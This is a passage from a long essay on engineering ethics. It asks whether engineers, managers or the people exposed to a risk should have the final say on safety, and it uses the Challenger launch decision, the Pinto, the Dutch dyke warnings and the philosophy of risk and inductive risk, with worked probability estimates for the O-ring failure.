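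Florman's argument therefore supports the authority of legislators more than that of managers. It would let managers decide how far to exceed the legal minimum, but the Pinto met that minimum. Legislators also can't set a sensible minimum if companies hide what their engineers know. Engineers still need the independence to report a danger that the law doesn't cover.

### Weighing safety against other things

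No useful product is free of risk. Florman wrote that even the most cautious engineer knows this and that "accidents will happen" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *Samuel Florman the continuing battle over technological progress*, 2022). Schlossberger gives examples from cars, where blind-spot monitors cost about $250, a package with anti-lock brakes and stability control cost $750 on one Ford, and lane-departure warnings cost $1,000 to $2,000. Any of these might save a life, but including every such device would add thousands of dollars to the price of a car. An engineer who refused to allow any avoidable risk would never finish designing one.

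Holding safety paramount therefore can't mean making everything as safe as possible. It could mean refusing to exceed an acceptable level of risk, but Schlossberger notes that someone then has to ask "acceptable to whom?" Van de Poel and Royakkers argue that engineers know more than other people about how large a risk is, but no more about whether it is acceptable. This is a strong objection to letting engineers decide alone. But managers have no special expertise in acceptable risk either, so the case for letting them decide has to rest on other things they know.

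A manager may know things about cost, delay and the harm of waiting that an engineer does not. For example, an engineer might want another month to test the brakes on a new ambulance. The extra tests may protect its crew and patients, but during that month patients will ride in an old ambulance whose brakes may be worse, and the engineer may know nothing about the old one. Somebody has to compare the two dangers, and that person needs information from more than one department.

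This reason depends on the information reaching the manager. Aldrich, in Houston, was in a better position than Boisjoly to consider the ice, the recovery ships and the O-rings together, but he never heard about Thiokol's objection. Davis observed that NASA had an elaborate system for getting engineers' advice at every step of an important decision. Paperwork moved up through that system fairly freely, but communication still broke down.

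The case also depends on how the manager weighs what she knows. Li and Hazelrigg (2023), in *The Potential for Incentive Structures to Prevent Significant Engineering Failures*, state that designs are best when engineers decide according to the preferences of the whole system or company. This is a good reason for engineers to follow a common policy on, say, weight and price. But if the company gives too little weight to the interests of people outside it, engineers who share its preferences will too.

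Companies usually reward managers for meeting schedules and making a profit, and managers have no professional code to counter that pressure. A manager who delays a product sees the cost in this quarter's figures, whereas the injuries from releasing it too early may happen years later, to strangers. So even a manager who has all the facts may give too much weight to the cost of delay.

Engineers are under some of the same pressure as managers. In the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *7 Concerns Regarding Ethics and Safety in Engineering*, d'Entremont warns that missing an important deadline might end an engineer's career. Giving engineers the decision would not free them from this pressure. Schlossberger answers that a professional commitment to put safety first helps counter market pressures, and that it is well worth losing the chance to save $11 on a Pinto.

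### Caution and the record of accidents

Engineers can also be too cautious, because they may have to live with the deaths if they approve a dangerous product but will probably never learn who would have benefited if they block a safe one. If a manager can't overrule an engineer who blocks a safe product, there may be nobody to correct the mistake.

Davis acknowledged that famous accidents are a poor guide to how often managers are right to overrule engineers. "When a manager correctly overrules an engineer, nothing newsworthy happens," he wrote. He assumed that engineers were likely to err on the side of safety and quality. Such errors may ruin a company but don't cause public scandals, whereas managers' errors can cause disasters that lead to inquiries. Bad engineering advice also tends to go unnoticed, because managers take the blame for a decision whether or not they relied on their engineers.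 The public asks about the advice when a manager has rejected it and people have died.

This is an important concession from someone who thought Lund should have refused. A long list of disasters in which managers ignored a warning doesn't show that managers usually do worse when they overrule engineers. Writers would also need to count the warnings that turned out to be mistaken.

The absence of an accident does not show that a manager was right. Suppose engineers correctly warn of a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and managers overrule them every time. About nine in ten of those decisions will end well, and the managers may conclude that the engineers worry too much. Before the Challenger accident, shuttles had returned safely even when hot gas had got past a primary O-ring. Pressure to meet a schedule gives managers another reason to misread such a record.

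An engineer who is too cautious may need a second opinion from someone other than a manager. When NSPE's ethics board supported engineers who refused to work on machinery they thought unsafe, it also advised sending their dispute with the machinery's designers to impartial experts, such as a technical society. This guards against an engineer's mistake without giving the decision to someone who gains from going ahead, but it takes time.

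### Accountability

The most distinctive argument for managers is that power and accountability should go together. A line manager answers for the whole result, including a late delivery or a lost contract. If an engineer can stop the project but doesn't answer for the consequences, the least risky choice for the engineer is to say no whenever there is any doubt. The manager then takes the blame for a delay she could not prevent. The engineer's veto could also make her less careful about safety, since she could assume the engineer would catch anything dangerous.

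How well this works depends on whom the manager answers to. Mason knew that the decision to launch was in effect Thiokol's, but he still did not wait for warmer weather. If a manager's superiors also care most about the schedule, answering to them will push her to take the risk. She may have changed jobs before anyone is hurt, and punishing her afterwards will not undo the harm.

A company could also make engineers accountable for their vetoes by requiring them to give reasons, reviewing those reasons later and treating repeated baseless objections as bad work. The argument is a good one against vetoes that nobody reviews, but these measures would make it much weaker.

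### When the people at risk are outsiders

The case for letting managers decide is strongest when only the company's interests are at stake. In one NSPE case, a company was losing sales to a cheaper competitor and told its engineers to redesign its product at lower quality and cost. Some engineers feared that customers would mistake the new product for the old one. The NSPE board treated this as a business decision for management, although it expected the engineers to point out any safety hazard in the new design.

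The case for letting managers decide is weaker when outsiders face the danger. Schlossberger observes that a risk is more acceptable when the people who take it also get the benefit. Outsiders may not benefit, and they can't discipline a manager whose decision they know nothing about.

Van de Poel and Royakkers describe such a case in the Netherlands, where officials rather than company managers had to act on the advice. In 1934 it emerged that some dykes were probably too low, and in 1939 an employee of the Public Works Agency supported this with models. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the agency, kept warning about the danger and earned the nickname "the new Cassandra". The agency and the responsible minister kept quiet, and van Veen reportedly had to swear silence. In 1953 a storm flood killed 1,835 people and forced more than 72,000 to leave their homes.

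The officials did not stand to profit from keeping quiet. They might have had good reasons not to raise every dyke at once, since that would have taken money from other public needs. But Van de Poel and Royakkers found no sign that anyone had improved the storm warnings or the aid networks, although doing so would probably have saved many lives. The people of Zeeland could not demand these measures because they did not know they were in danger.

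Part of the case for managers still holds when the public bears the risk. Every dyke carries some risk, engineers see only part of the problem, and somebody has to compare one danger to the public with another. A manager can reasonably overrule an engineer if waiting would put more outsiders in danger than going ahead. Lost profit is a much weaker reason, because the company would be protecting its own income by endangering people who had no say. The argument from accountability is also much weaker, unless the law or an outside regulator makes the manager answer to the people at risk.

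### What managers owe in return

Managers who claim the right to decide on engineers' advice must hear all of it, preferably from the people who know the problem best. An old version of the NSPE code required an engineer whose judgment was "overruled by non-technical authority" to "clearly point out the consequences". Such a warning is useful only if managers listen to it and can explain why they are going ahead anyway.

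Managers who reject engineers' advice should also record the advice, their reasons for rejecting it and who still disagrees, and send that record to anyone who will rely on the decision. If Kilminster's fax had come with a written account of Boisjoly's and Thompson's objections, Mulloy and Reinartz would have had something to pass on to Houston, and Thiokol's managers would have found it harder to count silence as agreement.

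Managers must protect the engineers who bring them bad news. The proposals Davis collected include an ombudsman to hear complaints, regular ethical investigations similar to financial audits, and rewards for employees who report problems the organization needs to know about. Such arrangements matter more under De George's rule, which requires engineers to report a serious danger as far up as the board before they go public.

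In 1990 Inez Austin, a senior process engineer at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, refused on safety grounds to approve a plan to pump radioactive waste from one underground tank to another. According to Van de Poel and Royakkers, her employer gave her the lowest ratings of her 11 years there, and she was advised to see a psychiatrist. She lost her job in 1996 after reporting a second problem. Engineers who see a colleague treated this way have good reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and their managers then decide without the advice that was supposed to inform them.

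## The case for leaving the choice to the people exposed to the risk

A company whose managers listen carefully to its engineers can still decide to put other people in danger. According to a third view, neither engineers nor managers may accept a serious risk on behalf of someone else. The people who could be hurt should decide, and if there are too many of them to ask, a public body should decide for them.

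Davis came close to this view when he wrote that Lund could either refuse to approve the launch or insist on a briefing for the astronauts. But if the choice belongs to the crew, someone has to ask them, even when every engineer and manager in the company thinks the risk is worth taking.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

William Lowrance drew the distinction behind this view in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). Scientists and engineers can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but no measurement can settle whether the risk is acceptable. Lowrance defined safety by that judgment: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable" (quoted in Carl Mitcham's encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*). So an engineer who calls a bridge safe is giving an opinion about how much risk other people should accept, as well as about the steel.

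In a *Physics Today* editorial on the book, *Public safety* (1976), Harold L. Davis concluded that once scientists have made the risks known, the public or its representatives must decide whether to accept them. The Open University teaches the same division of work and adds that no group has a privileged right to decide.

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought Lowrance's definition conceded too much. As Mitcham explains, people who campaigned against a health hazard used to have the clear goal of getting rid of it. Once they have to argue about acceptable risk, they must weigh things on which nobody agrees. Winner was right that a company can use such arguments to put off fixing a known hazard. But since no useful product is free of risk, somebody still has to decide when to stop reducing it.

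Measuring a risk is also less purely technical than Lowrance's distinction suggests. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagined checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but he would not let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger, and he thought this was reasonable. How much evidence we need before we treat something as known depends on what happens if we are wrong.

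In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) argues that estimating a risk and judging it are harder to separate in technology than in medicine. Doctors test a drug under controlled conditions and prescribe it for a narrow purpose. To estimate the risk of a new machine, experts have to guess how and where people will use it and what might make it fail, and their guesses differ.

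These arguments do not give the decision back to engineers. If an estimate depends partly on how much certainty somebody wants, the people who would suffer from a mistake have a good claim to decide how much is enough. On the evening before the launch, Mulloy wanted firmer evidence that the cold was dangerous, while someone about to board the shuttle might have wanted firmer evidence that it was safe.

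### Engineering as an experiment on society

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983) that engineering is a kind of experiment on society. Engineers cannot find out everything about a new product in advance, and they learn the rest when people use it. Martin and Schinzinger thought engineers therefore needed something like the informed consent that medical researchers need from their subjects. In *Society as a laboratory*, Krohn and Weyer (1994) made the related argument that scientists take on more responsibility as they increasingly test their research outside the laboratory.

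Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, counts a technology as experimental only if people have little experience of operating it. Without this limit, all engineering would be an experiment, and a town would need its residents' consent for every footbridge. By this definition, a new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but the shuttle's booster joints at 29°F were, because no O-ring had flown below 53°F.

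The textbook chapter *The Engineer's Responsibility to Assess and Manage Risk* (2019) gives three conditions for consent: the person must not be coerced, must have the relevant information, and must be competent to evaluate it. Workers with no other job to go to do not meet the first condition, as Davis also saw. Neighbors who do not complain about a factory's fumes may not meet the second, because they may not know what is in them.

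### When one person may expose another to risk

Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would stop nearly everything. As Hansson pointed out, you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, which would create "a society of stalemates". Asking what people would agree to if they sat down together does not help much, because reasonable people follow different rules when they do not know what will happen. Some try to avoid the worst outcome, while others go by the average outcome.

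Hansson also rejected the usual alternative of adding up everybody's risks and benefits and choosing the best total. He described a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, so about ten deaths are likely. Sending the repairman gives the better total. Hansson thought that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair and infringe his rights. The total also doesn't account for whether he has volunteered.

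Hansson started instead from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asked what could override it. A greater benefit to someone else is not enough, since that would let one person exploit another. Requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk is too strict, because one person could then stop all traffic on the grounds that strangers' driving endangers them without benefiting them.

Hansson then allowed people to trade risks. I accept the danger from your car because you accept the danger from mine. The trade can also be indirect. I breathe the fumes of a factory whose products I never buy, while someone far away breathes the fumes of a factory that supplies me. The whole system of risk-taking must work to my advantage. But a society could meet that condition even if one class did all the dangerous work and ended up barely better off than it would be outside society. His final rule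 therefore also requires the system to be equitable.

This rule answers the objection about stalemates. It also requires a company to show why it may expose each person to a risk, not only that the risk is small compared with the total benefit.

However, the rule does not settle who judges whether the system is fair, and a company could easily decide that its own customers were getting a good deal. Hansson's later paper, *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), proposes sorting people by whether they face the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations. Thiokol's managers made the decision and stood to benefit from it without facing the danger, which fell on a crew that had no say. Managers in that position are badly placed to judge what is fair to the people at risk.

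### What the crew knew and what a real choice required

Like the crew, other astronauts did not know about the danger from the O-rings. Paul Weitz, deputy to chief astronaut John Young, told the Rogers Commission that the astronauts' office had not been aware of any concern about the rings, let alone about the effect of cold on them. *Towards a Social Ethics of Technology* treats informed consent as an arrangement missing from the launch decision, and suggests that it was missing again before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003.

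Astronauts volunteer for dangerous work, but agreeing to the general dangers of spaceflight does not mean agreeing to a particular fault that only other people know about. Similarly, a passenger who knows that ferries sometimes sink has not agreed to sail on one with a leaking bow door that only the captain knows about.

The crew may not have consented to the danger from ice either. Davis believed they had full information about it, but the Rogers Commission found that even the officials who decided to launch did not clearly understand that Rockwell, which built the orbiter, thought the ice made a launch unsafe. Unless the crew knew more than those officials, they could not have knowingly accepted that risk.

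To make a real choice about the O-rings, the crew would have needed to know about the soot from January 1985, the missing tests, Thiokol's first recommendation, and the objections some engineers still had after the managers changed their minds. Kilminster's fax would not have been enough. They would have been better served by hearing from Boisjoly and from someone who disagreed with him. Neither could have given them a probability of failure, because nobody had calculated one.

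Several of the crew were engineers or test pilots, and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, could have followed Boisjoly's comparison of a brick with a sponge without the calculations. Pressure to agree would have been a bigger problem. An astronaut who refused to fly might have worried about never getting another flight, and seven people answering in front of one another might all have said yes. NASA would have had to ask them separately, treat one refusal as enough to delay the launch, and promise not to hold it against anyone. It was reasonable to ask for unanimous consent because the crew was so small and a refusal would probably have delayed the launch by only a day or two.

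The Rogers Commission recommended a shuttle safety panel that would include the astronaut office, a weaker measure than letting the crew decide. An astronaut representative has time to study a fault long before a flight and can object without giving up a seat on it. But the panel might not have helped Challenger's crew, because NASA's managers endorsed each shuttle's readiness at a review about a week before it flew, and Thiokol objected the evening before the launch. The representative would have needed the right to reopen the decision that late.

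### When there are too many people to ask

When there are too many people to brief individually, Martin and Schinzinger propose that engineers publish the information a rational person would need, and that a group with similar interests and a similar exposure to the risk consent on everyone's behalf.

Van de Poel doubted that individual consent would work. If the whole group has to agree, one member can block a technology that would greatly benefit everyone else. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented. And with a new technology, the information a rational person would need to decide may not exist yet. He replaced individual consent with a list of 16 conditions, one of which is approval by a democratically legitimate body. Others require that people can influence the experiment and withdraw from it, that someone monitors it and can stop it, and that it starts small.

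The condition that people can withdraw is easy to meet for some technologies and nearly impossible for others. Someone who distrusts a sunscreen with nanoparticles can buy another brand, but people who live near a nuclear reactor can't escape its risks without moving. They depend on a public authority to act for them, and the usual ways of doing this all have faults.

Legislation lets elected representatives set a standard before anyone builds anything, but they often learn from an accident what the standard should have covered. *The Engineer's Responsibility to Assess and Manage Risk* describes a boiler that exploded in a telephone company's building in Yonkers, New York, in 1962. The boiler ran at such low pressure that the engineering code for boilers did not apply to it. Its relief valve had rusted shut, and electricians had left the fuel cutoff disconnected. The boiler shot through the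 wall into a cafeteria at lunchtime, killing 25 people and seriously injuring almost 100. New York State later required someone to operate such relief valves by hand every day.

A regulator's license covers a particular airplane or plant, so it can deal with dangers that legislators did not foresee, but only if the regulator hears about them. *Towards a Social Ethics of Technology* notes that engineers at subcontractors on the DC-10 airliner had no legal way to report their concerns about the plane to the FAA. Regulators who care more about preventing harm than about avoiding false alarms may also refuse a product that well-informed users would have chosen.

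Voters can punish an elected body for a bad decision on a specific project, but most of them may not face the risk. A proposed port for liquefied natural gas on the Texas coast would have supplied much of the United States, while only the people living nearby would have faced the danger of an explosion. Van de Poel calls the general problem a tyranny of the majority, and he added conditions on fair distribution and the protection of vulnerable people to guard against it.

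Public hearings let people exposed to a risk speak, but officials do not have to act on what they hear. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration held hearings in May and June 1978 on a standard for substances that cause cancer. The hearings drew more participants than any others in the agency's history, according to Lynn's *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (1986), but the standard never came into force. Asveld found that European governments that invite laypeople to help assess a technology also treat the results as advice.

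Excluding people from decisions about the risks they face can be worse than including them. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) describes Michigan residents who scattered nails on their roads to stop the state from burying contaminated cattle nearby. In New Jersey, citizens took hostage some of the officials who had excluded them from decisions about a hazardous waste facility.

Of the four, an elected body has the best claim to set the general limit on a risk, because the people exposed to it can at least vote. A regulator is better placed to apply that limit to a particular design, preferably after a hearing. Where most of the danger falls on a small group, as at the gas port, the authority should negotiate with that group and offer compensation instead of relying on a national vote. But no payment can make up for a death, and some people would have refused any amount.

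### Public mistakes and hidden facts

Many experts think the public is too poorly informed to make these decisions. Linda Fisher, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, complained in 1992 that public opinion set many of her agency's priorities, and that people often worried about the wrong things. *The Engineer's Responsibility to Assess and Manage Risk* cites some evidence for this view, a study in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate yearly deaths from activities such as smoking, driving and skiing. Experts made mistakes, but laypeople made bigger ones.

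But part of the disagreement is about what makes a risk acceptable. The same chapter reports that people will generally accept a risk about a thousand times greater if they take it voluntarily. Someone who smokes but objects to a toxic waste dump next door may understand the probabilities correctly. Experts' estimates for new technologies can also be very poor. Mitcham writes that risk assessments are usually wrong by a factor of at least 10,000, and that most are too low. Hansson adds that it is rational for a layperson to allow for the chance that the experts are wrong.

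The public's mistakes about risk are a good reason to let experts estimate the probabilities, but a weaker reason to let experts decide what is acceptable. We let patients refuse an operation even when they misunderstand the statistics. But a patient's mistake mostly harms the patient, whereas a town that blocks a safe factory also deprives people elsewhere of jobs and products. This is a reason to give a group's refusal great weight without always making it final.

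Another objection is that public authorities depend on the company for their facts. This is harder to answer, and it also weakened Florman's case for relying on the law. If the company's report is misleading, the public only appears to have a choice. Protecting engineers who report directly to the authority would help.

Even an honest company may have nothing to report. Hansson imagined a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. About five more of them get the disease, but no study could tell this from chance. He estimated that for common fatal diseases, a danger that kills as many as one person in 100 can go undetected. Most proposals for what counts as a negligible risk are far lower, around one in 100,000 or one in a million. He suggested using large safety factors to close the gap. If a regulator cannot detect any harm at a certain dose, it might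 allow only a thousandth of that dose. People would then be deciding how much caution they want, which they can do without knowing the true risk.

### What engineers and managers still decide

Engineers would still estimate the risks and would have to explain them to the authorities and the people exposed. *The Engineer's Responsibility to Assess and Manage Risk* holds that engineers have a professional duty to contribute to public debate and to be open about the limits of their estimates. They would also have to notice when a danger goes beyond what people have already accepted, as a launch at 29°F did. An engineer could still refuse to sign a design that broke the profession's standards, but could not forbid well-informed adults to take a risk that fell only on themselves.

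Managers would still choose among designs, prices and schedules within the limits that the people at risk, or a public body acting for them, had accepted. They could be more careful without asking anyone, unless the extra care endangered someone else. If there was no time to ask, they would normally have to wait. But if waiting is more dangerous for the same people, as it may be for patients riding in an old ambulance, managers should choose the smaller danger and tell them as soon as possible. Waiting for warmer weather would not have put the Challenger crew in more danger. Thiokol's managers could have held to their first recommendation without asking the crew, but they would have needed the crew's agreement to launch in the cold.

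## Whether decisions can be sorted into engineering and management ones

People who disagree about who should have the final say on safety still agree that engineers should make some decisions and other people should make the rest. They need a way to tell these decisions apart, preferably before a dispute arises. Harris, Pritchard and Rabins offer a test in their textbook *Engineering Ethics* (2019) and use it to argue that the decision to launch Challenger belonged to engineers.

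### The test and the two valves

A proper engineering decision is one that engineers should make, or that engineering standards should at least govern. A decision qualifies if it involves "technical matters that require engineering expertise" or if it falls under the ethical standards in engineering codes, especially the duty to protect the public's health and safety.

A proper management decision is one that managers should make, or that management considerations should at least govern. It must involve the organization's well-being, which includes cost, scheduling, marketing, and employee morale or welfare, and it must not force engineers or other professionals "to make unacceptable compromises with their own technical or ethical standards".

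Many decisions involve both safety and cost. Under this test, managers may make such a decision only if it does not force an unacceptable compromise on the engineers. Harris, Pritchard and Rabins leave "unacceptable", "technical matters" and "safety" undefined because they doubt that any definition would settle the disputed cases. Instead, they compare a disputed case with clear ones.

In their clear engineering case, an engineer named Johnson is helping to design a chemical plant for her own company and has to choose between two valves. A friend of her manager sells valve B, which falls below the minimum specifications for the job and has caused several fatal disasters. Valve A shuts off faster and malfunctions less often in an emergency. It costs 5% more, which the company can easily afford. The choice takes technical knowledge and affects people's safety, and the extra cost hardly matters,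 so engineers should make it.

Now suppose the valves are equally good and safe. Valve B is 15% cheaper, would arrive much sooner, and comes from a company that might buy some of the products Johnson's company makes. Valve A's maker could become an even bigger customer, but only after a long and expensive effort to win it over. An engineer could accept either valve, so managers should decide.

In a third version, valve A has a slightly better long-term reliability record, while valve B is quicker to obtain and 10% cheaper. Harris, Pritchard and Rabins think reasonable people could disagree about who should choose. They would compare this case with the two clear ones on technical expertise, safety, cost, scheduling and marketing, and ask which it resembles more. They warn against simply counting the features on each side, because one may matter far more than the others.

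The unsafe valve is an easy case largely because someone had already decided how good a valve for that job must be, so Johnson only has to check whether valve B meets that standard. In the third version, both valves could meet the specification, and the question is how much a little extra safety is worth. According to the textbook, it is not clear that the engineers' judgment should prevail if they want "much more than acceptable safety or quality".

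### The Challenger launch under the test

Mason told the Rogers Commission that managers had to decide because the engineers disagreed and nobody could calculate how long the seal would take to move. Harris, Pritchard and Rabins consider how these reasons might make the launch a management decision. If engineers disagree or have no figures, a launch does not clearly violate an engineering standard, so a manager who approves it is not forcing an unacceptable compromise on anyone. The launch also affected Thiokol's well-being, since the company could not be sure that NASA would renew its contract.

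They doubt that the engineers were really divided, because Boisjoly later recalled Mason asking if he was the only one who wanted to fly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in his account on the Online Ethics Center website, Boisjoly places the question in the managers' own discussion. Mason may only have been unsure what the other managers thought.

Harris, Pritchard and Rabins give four reasons for treating the launch as an engineering decision anyway:

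- Nothing suggested that a recommendation to wait would threaten Thiokol's survival or do it fundamental harm.
- Engineers prefer to change their criteria in small steps, and this launch would be more than 20°F colder than any before it.
- The data were limited but seemed to point toward disaster, and engineers know that materials like those in the O-rings are sensitive to temperature.
- Lives were at stake, so the codes required unusual caution, especially as the crew had not consented to the special danger.

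They add that the reversed burden of proof seriously threatened the engineers' duty to protect life. They conclude that engineers should have had the final say, even though the launch was not a perfect example of an engineering decision.

Some of these reasons are better than others. A decision can be one for managers without threatening the company's survival. In the valve example, a 15% saving and a possible customer were enough. The launch involved the schedule and a major customer, so it met that condition. Mulloy and Mason disputed that the data pointed toward disaster, but nobody disputed the size of the temperature step, so it is better evidence. Thiokol was leaving the range in which its flight experience could support a recommendation, and it takes engineering knowledge to see why that matters.

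Danger to life is a strong reason for caution, but it does not by itself make a decision an engineering one, because almost every decision about a shuttle, a car or a bridge affects somebody's safety. The textbook responds by limiting engineers' claim to decisions about acceptable safety. But then we cannot tell whose decision it is until we know what level of risk is acceptable, and, as Lowrance argued, measurement cannot settle what is acceptable.

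In *Explaining Disasters*, Harris (1995) granted that managers at Thiokol and NASA could have listened to the engineers with an open mind and still concluded "in good faith that the engineering evidence was not compelling". He wrote that they might have been mistaken without violating the principles of sound management. This gives managers some part in judging technical evidence, which fits poorly with the textbook's view that the engineers should have had the final say.

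### When evidence is strong enough

Hansson's example of the unloaded revolver suggested that whether evidence is compelling is not a purely technical question. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had already given a general argument for this. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never completely proves, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but could be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

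Statisticians face the same choice when they set a significance level. A researcher who uses the common 5% level will report an effect in one of every twenty tests where none exists, and she cannot calculate whether this is the right risk to take. Philosophers call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk. The phrase comes from Carl Hempel, as Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*.

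In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas gives two examples of accepting one kind of error to avoid a worse one. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having so that they don't miss a real one. Courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

Kilminster wrote in his fax that the temperature data were inconclusive. By Rudner's argument, we cannot tell whether inconclusive data justify a launch until we know whether it would be worse to launch an unsafe shuttle or to delay a safe one. When NASA's managers seemed to demand proof that the motor would fail, they were treating a needless delay as the worse mistake, although they sounded as if they were only asking for better data.

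An engineer could try to avoid the problem by reporting the probability of failure and letting someone else decide whether it is too high. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) defended this division of work with the example of a batch of polio vaccine that had passed a test for live virus. A doctor inoculating children needs to be more certain that the batch is safe than a vet inoculating pet monkeys. Simply accepting that the vaccine is safe cannot serve them both, so a scientist can instead tell them the probability and let each decide.

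Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 10%, and so must again decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists do not need to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, although he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He seems right on this point, since someone can offer odds on a horse race without first deciding that the odds are certainly correct.

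Still, engineers have to make other choices before they have a probability to report. Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Someone unsure about a slide has to record it one way or the other. Calling too many doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer than it is, and calling too many cancerous leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s found less cancer, and its results helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

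Douglas thought that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence to demand, but not as a substitute for evidence. An engineer who believes that the chance of failure is one in ten should not report it as one in two just because lives are at stake. If the engineer did, a manager who was already allowing for the danger to those lives would count it twice.

Douglas also did not think that scientists could leave others to consider all the consequences, since scientists may be the only people who know what could go wrong. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, several physicists realized that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was extremely small. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, and even fewer could have ruled it out.

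### The cost of waiting and the cost of failure

If we know the probability of failure, we can calculate how much someone would have to care about avoiding a delay to justify launching in the cold. In 1989 three statisticians used data from the 23 launches before the Challenger accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in the booster joints. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F.

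Jeffrey's rule for a rational choice was to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the best total. Let C be the cost of waiting for warmer weather, and H the harm of losing the shuttle and its crew, measured on the same scale. The expected harm of launching in the cold is 0.13 × H. Waiting costs C, and a danger of 0.02 × H remains. Launching in the cold is better only if

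0.13 × H < C + 0.02 × H, or 0.11 × H < C.

On these figures, someone who approved the launch would have to think that losing seven people and a shuttle (H) was less than about nine times as bad as waiting for a warmer day (C).

Both estimates are minimums, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but a much smaller gap would lead to the same decision. If the cold added one percentage point to the danger instead of eleven, launching would be justified only if H were less than 100 times C. If it added a tenth of a point, H would have to be less than 1,000 times C. Anyone who believed that the cold made even a small difference would have found it hard to justify launching to save a day or two.

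Mulloy's reported question about April suggests that NASA's managers may have had a longer delay in mind. Suppose Thiokol's temperature limit had delayed NASA by three months. Harris points out that the accident virtually stopped American space exploration for two years, which is eight times as long. That delay alone would almost have reached the limit of nine, without counting the loss of the crew or the shuttle.

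Other decisions are less clear-cut. In the earlier example of an ambulance with new brakes, waiting leaves patients in an old vehicle that may be more dangerous, so C includes some risk to life and may be as hard to estimate as the danger from the new brakes.

A more cautious rule than Jeffrey's, choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, would not have helped Thiokol. The shuttle could also fail in warm weather, so the only way to rule out losing it was never to fly. Jeffrey called applying such a rule everywhere "an unprofitable extreme of caution", though he accepted that maximum caution sometimes makes sense.

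### The numbers engineers could supply

Nobody at Thiokol had a figure like 13% on the evening before the launch. After the accident, the National Research Council's Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit showed how engineers could estimate one. The committee's paper, *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, divides the failure of a joint into four steps and estimates the chance of each step if the ones before it have happened. It presents the result only as an illustration of the method.

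| Step | Chance at 31°F | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the primary O-ring | 95% | Trend across 23 launches |
| Gas also gets past the primary ring | 29% | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| Gas erodes the secondary ring | 29% | 2 of 7 cases |
| The secondary ring fails | Unknown | No failures before Challenger |

Multiplying the first three chances gives about 8% (0.0792). If A is the unknown chance in the last row, each joint has a 0.0792 × A chance of failing. The shuttle had six such joints, and the chance that at least one of them fails is

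1 − (1 − 0.0792 × A)⁶.

The 95% figure is uncertain because the analysts had to extend the trend far below the temperature of the coldest flight. Their 90% confidence interval ran from 50% to 100%. They had no failures to count for A, so they suggested that an expert on the joints estimate it from other evidence.

Part of that evidence was the memo Boisjoly had sent Lund six months before the launch. In another kind of joint, the primary ring had never sealed and the secondary ring had then eroded. Boisjoly (1985), in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, warned that if the same thing happened in one of the joints between the booster's cylinders, it would be "a jump ball" (in basketball, a toss of the ball between two opposing players) whether the joint held.

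If Boisjoly meant an even chance, A is 0.5 and the formula gives about a 22% chance of failure for the launch. If A is 0.25, it gives about 11%, and the committee's 90% interval was 1% to 12%. If A is 0.05, it gives about 2%. So engineers who agreed about every flight and test could still have disagreed widely about the danger. Even the lowest figure would have been useful to the managers, because they could have compared it with the danger in warm weather.

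Giving a number also avoids misunderstandings. The committee criticized a NASA procedure in which engineers rated failures with words such as "likely". "Very unlikely" seemed to mean about one in a million in one column of the form, but could mean about one in a hundred in another.

Even so, a manager who saw only the committee's final percentage would not have known that it depended on the kind of choice Douglas described. The committee counted a primary ring as failed only if gas had both eroded it and got past it. On the 75°F flight in October 1985, gas got past the ring in two of these joints without eroding it, so neither counted as a failure. Yet warm-weather leaks like these were Mulloy's main evidence that temperature was not the cause. An analyst who counted every leak might have found a weaker effect of cold. The committee had a reason for its choice, since leaks without erosion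 were rare in these joints and erosion seemed to be a cause of leaks.

Better tests could have narrowed the range for A, but they could not have shown how much delay was worth accepting to protect seven people. Managers had no special training in weighing delay against safety either.

### Herkert's charge

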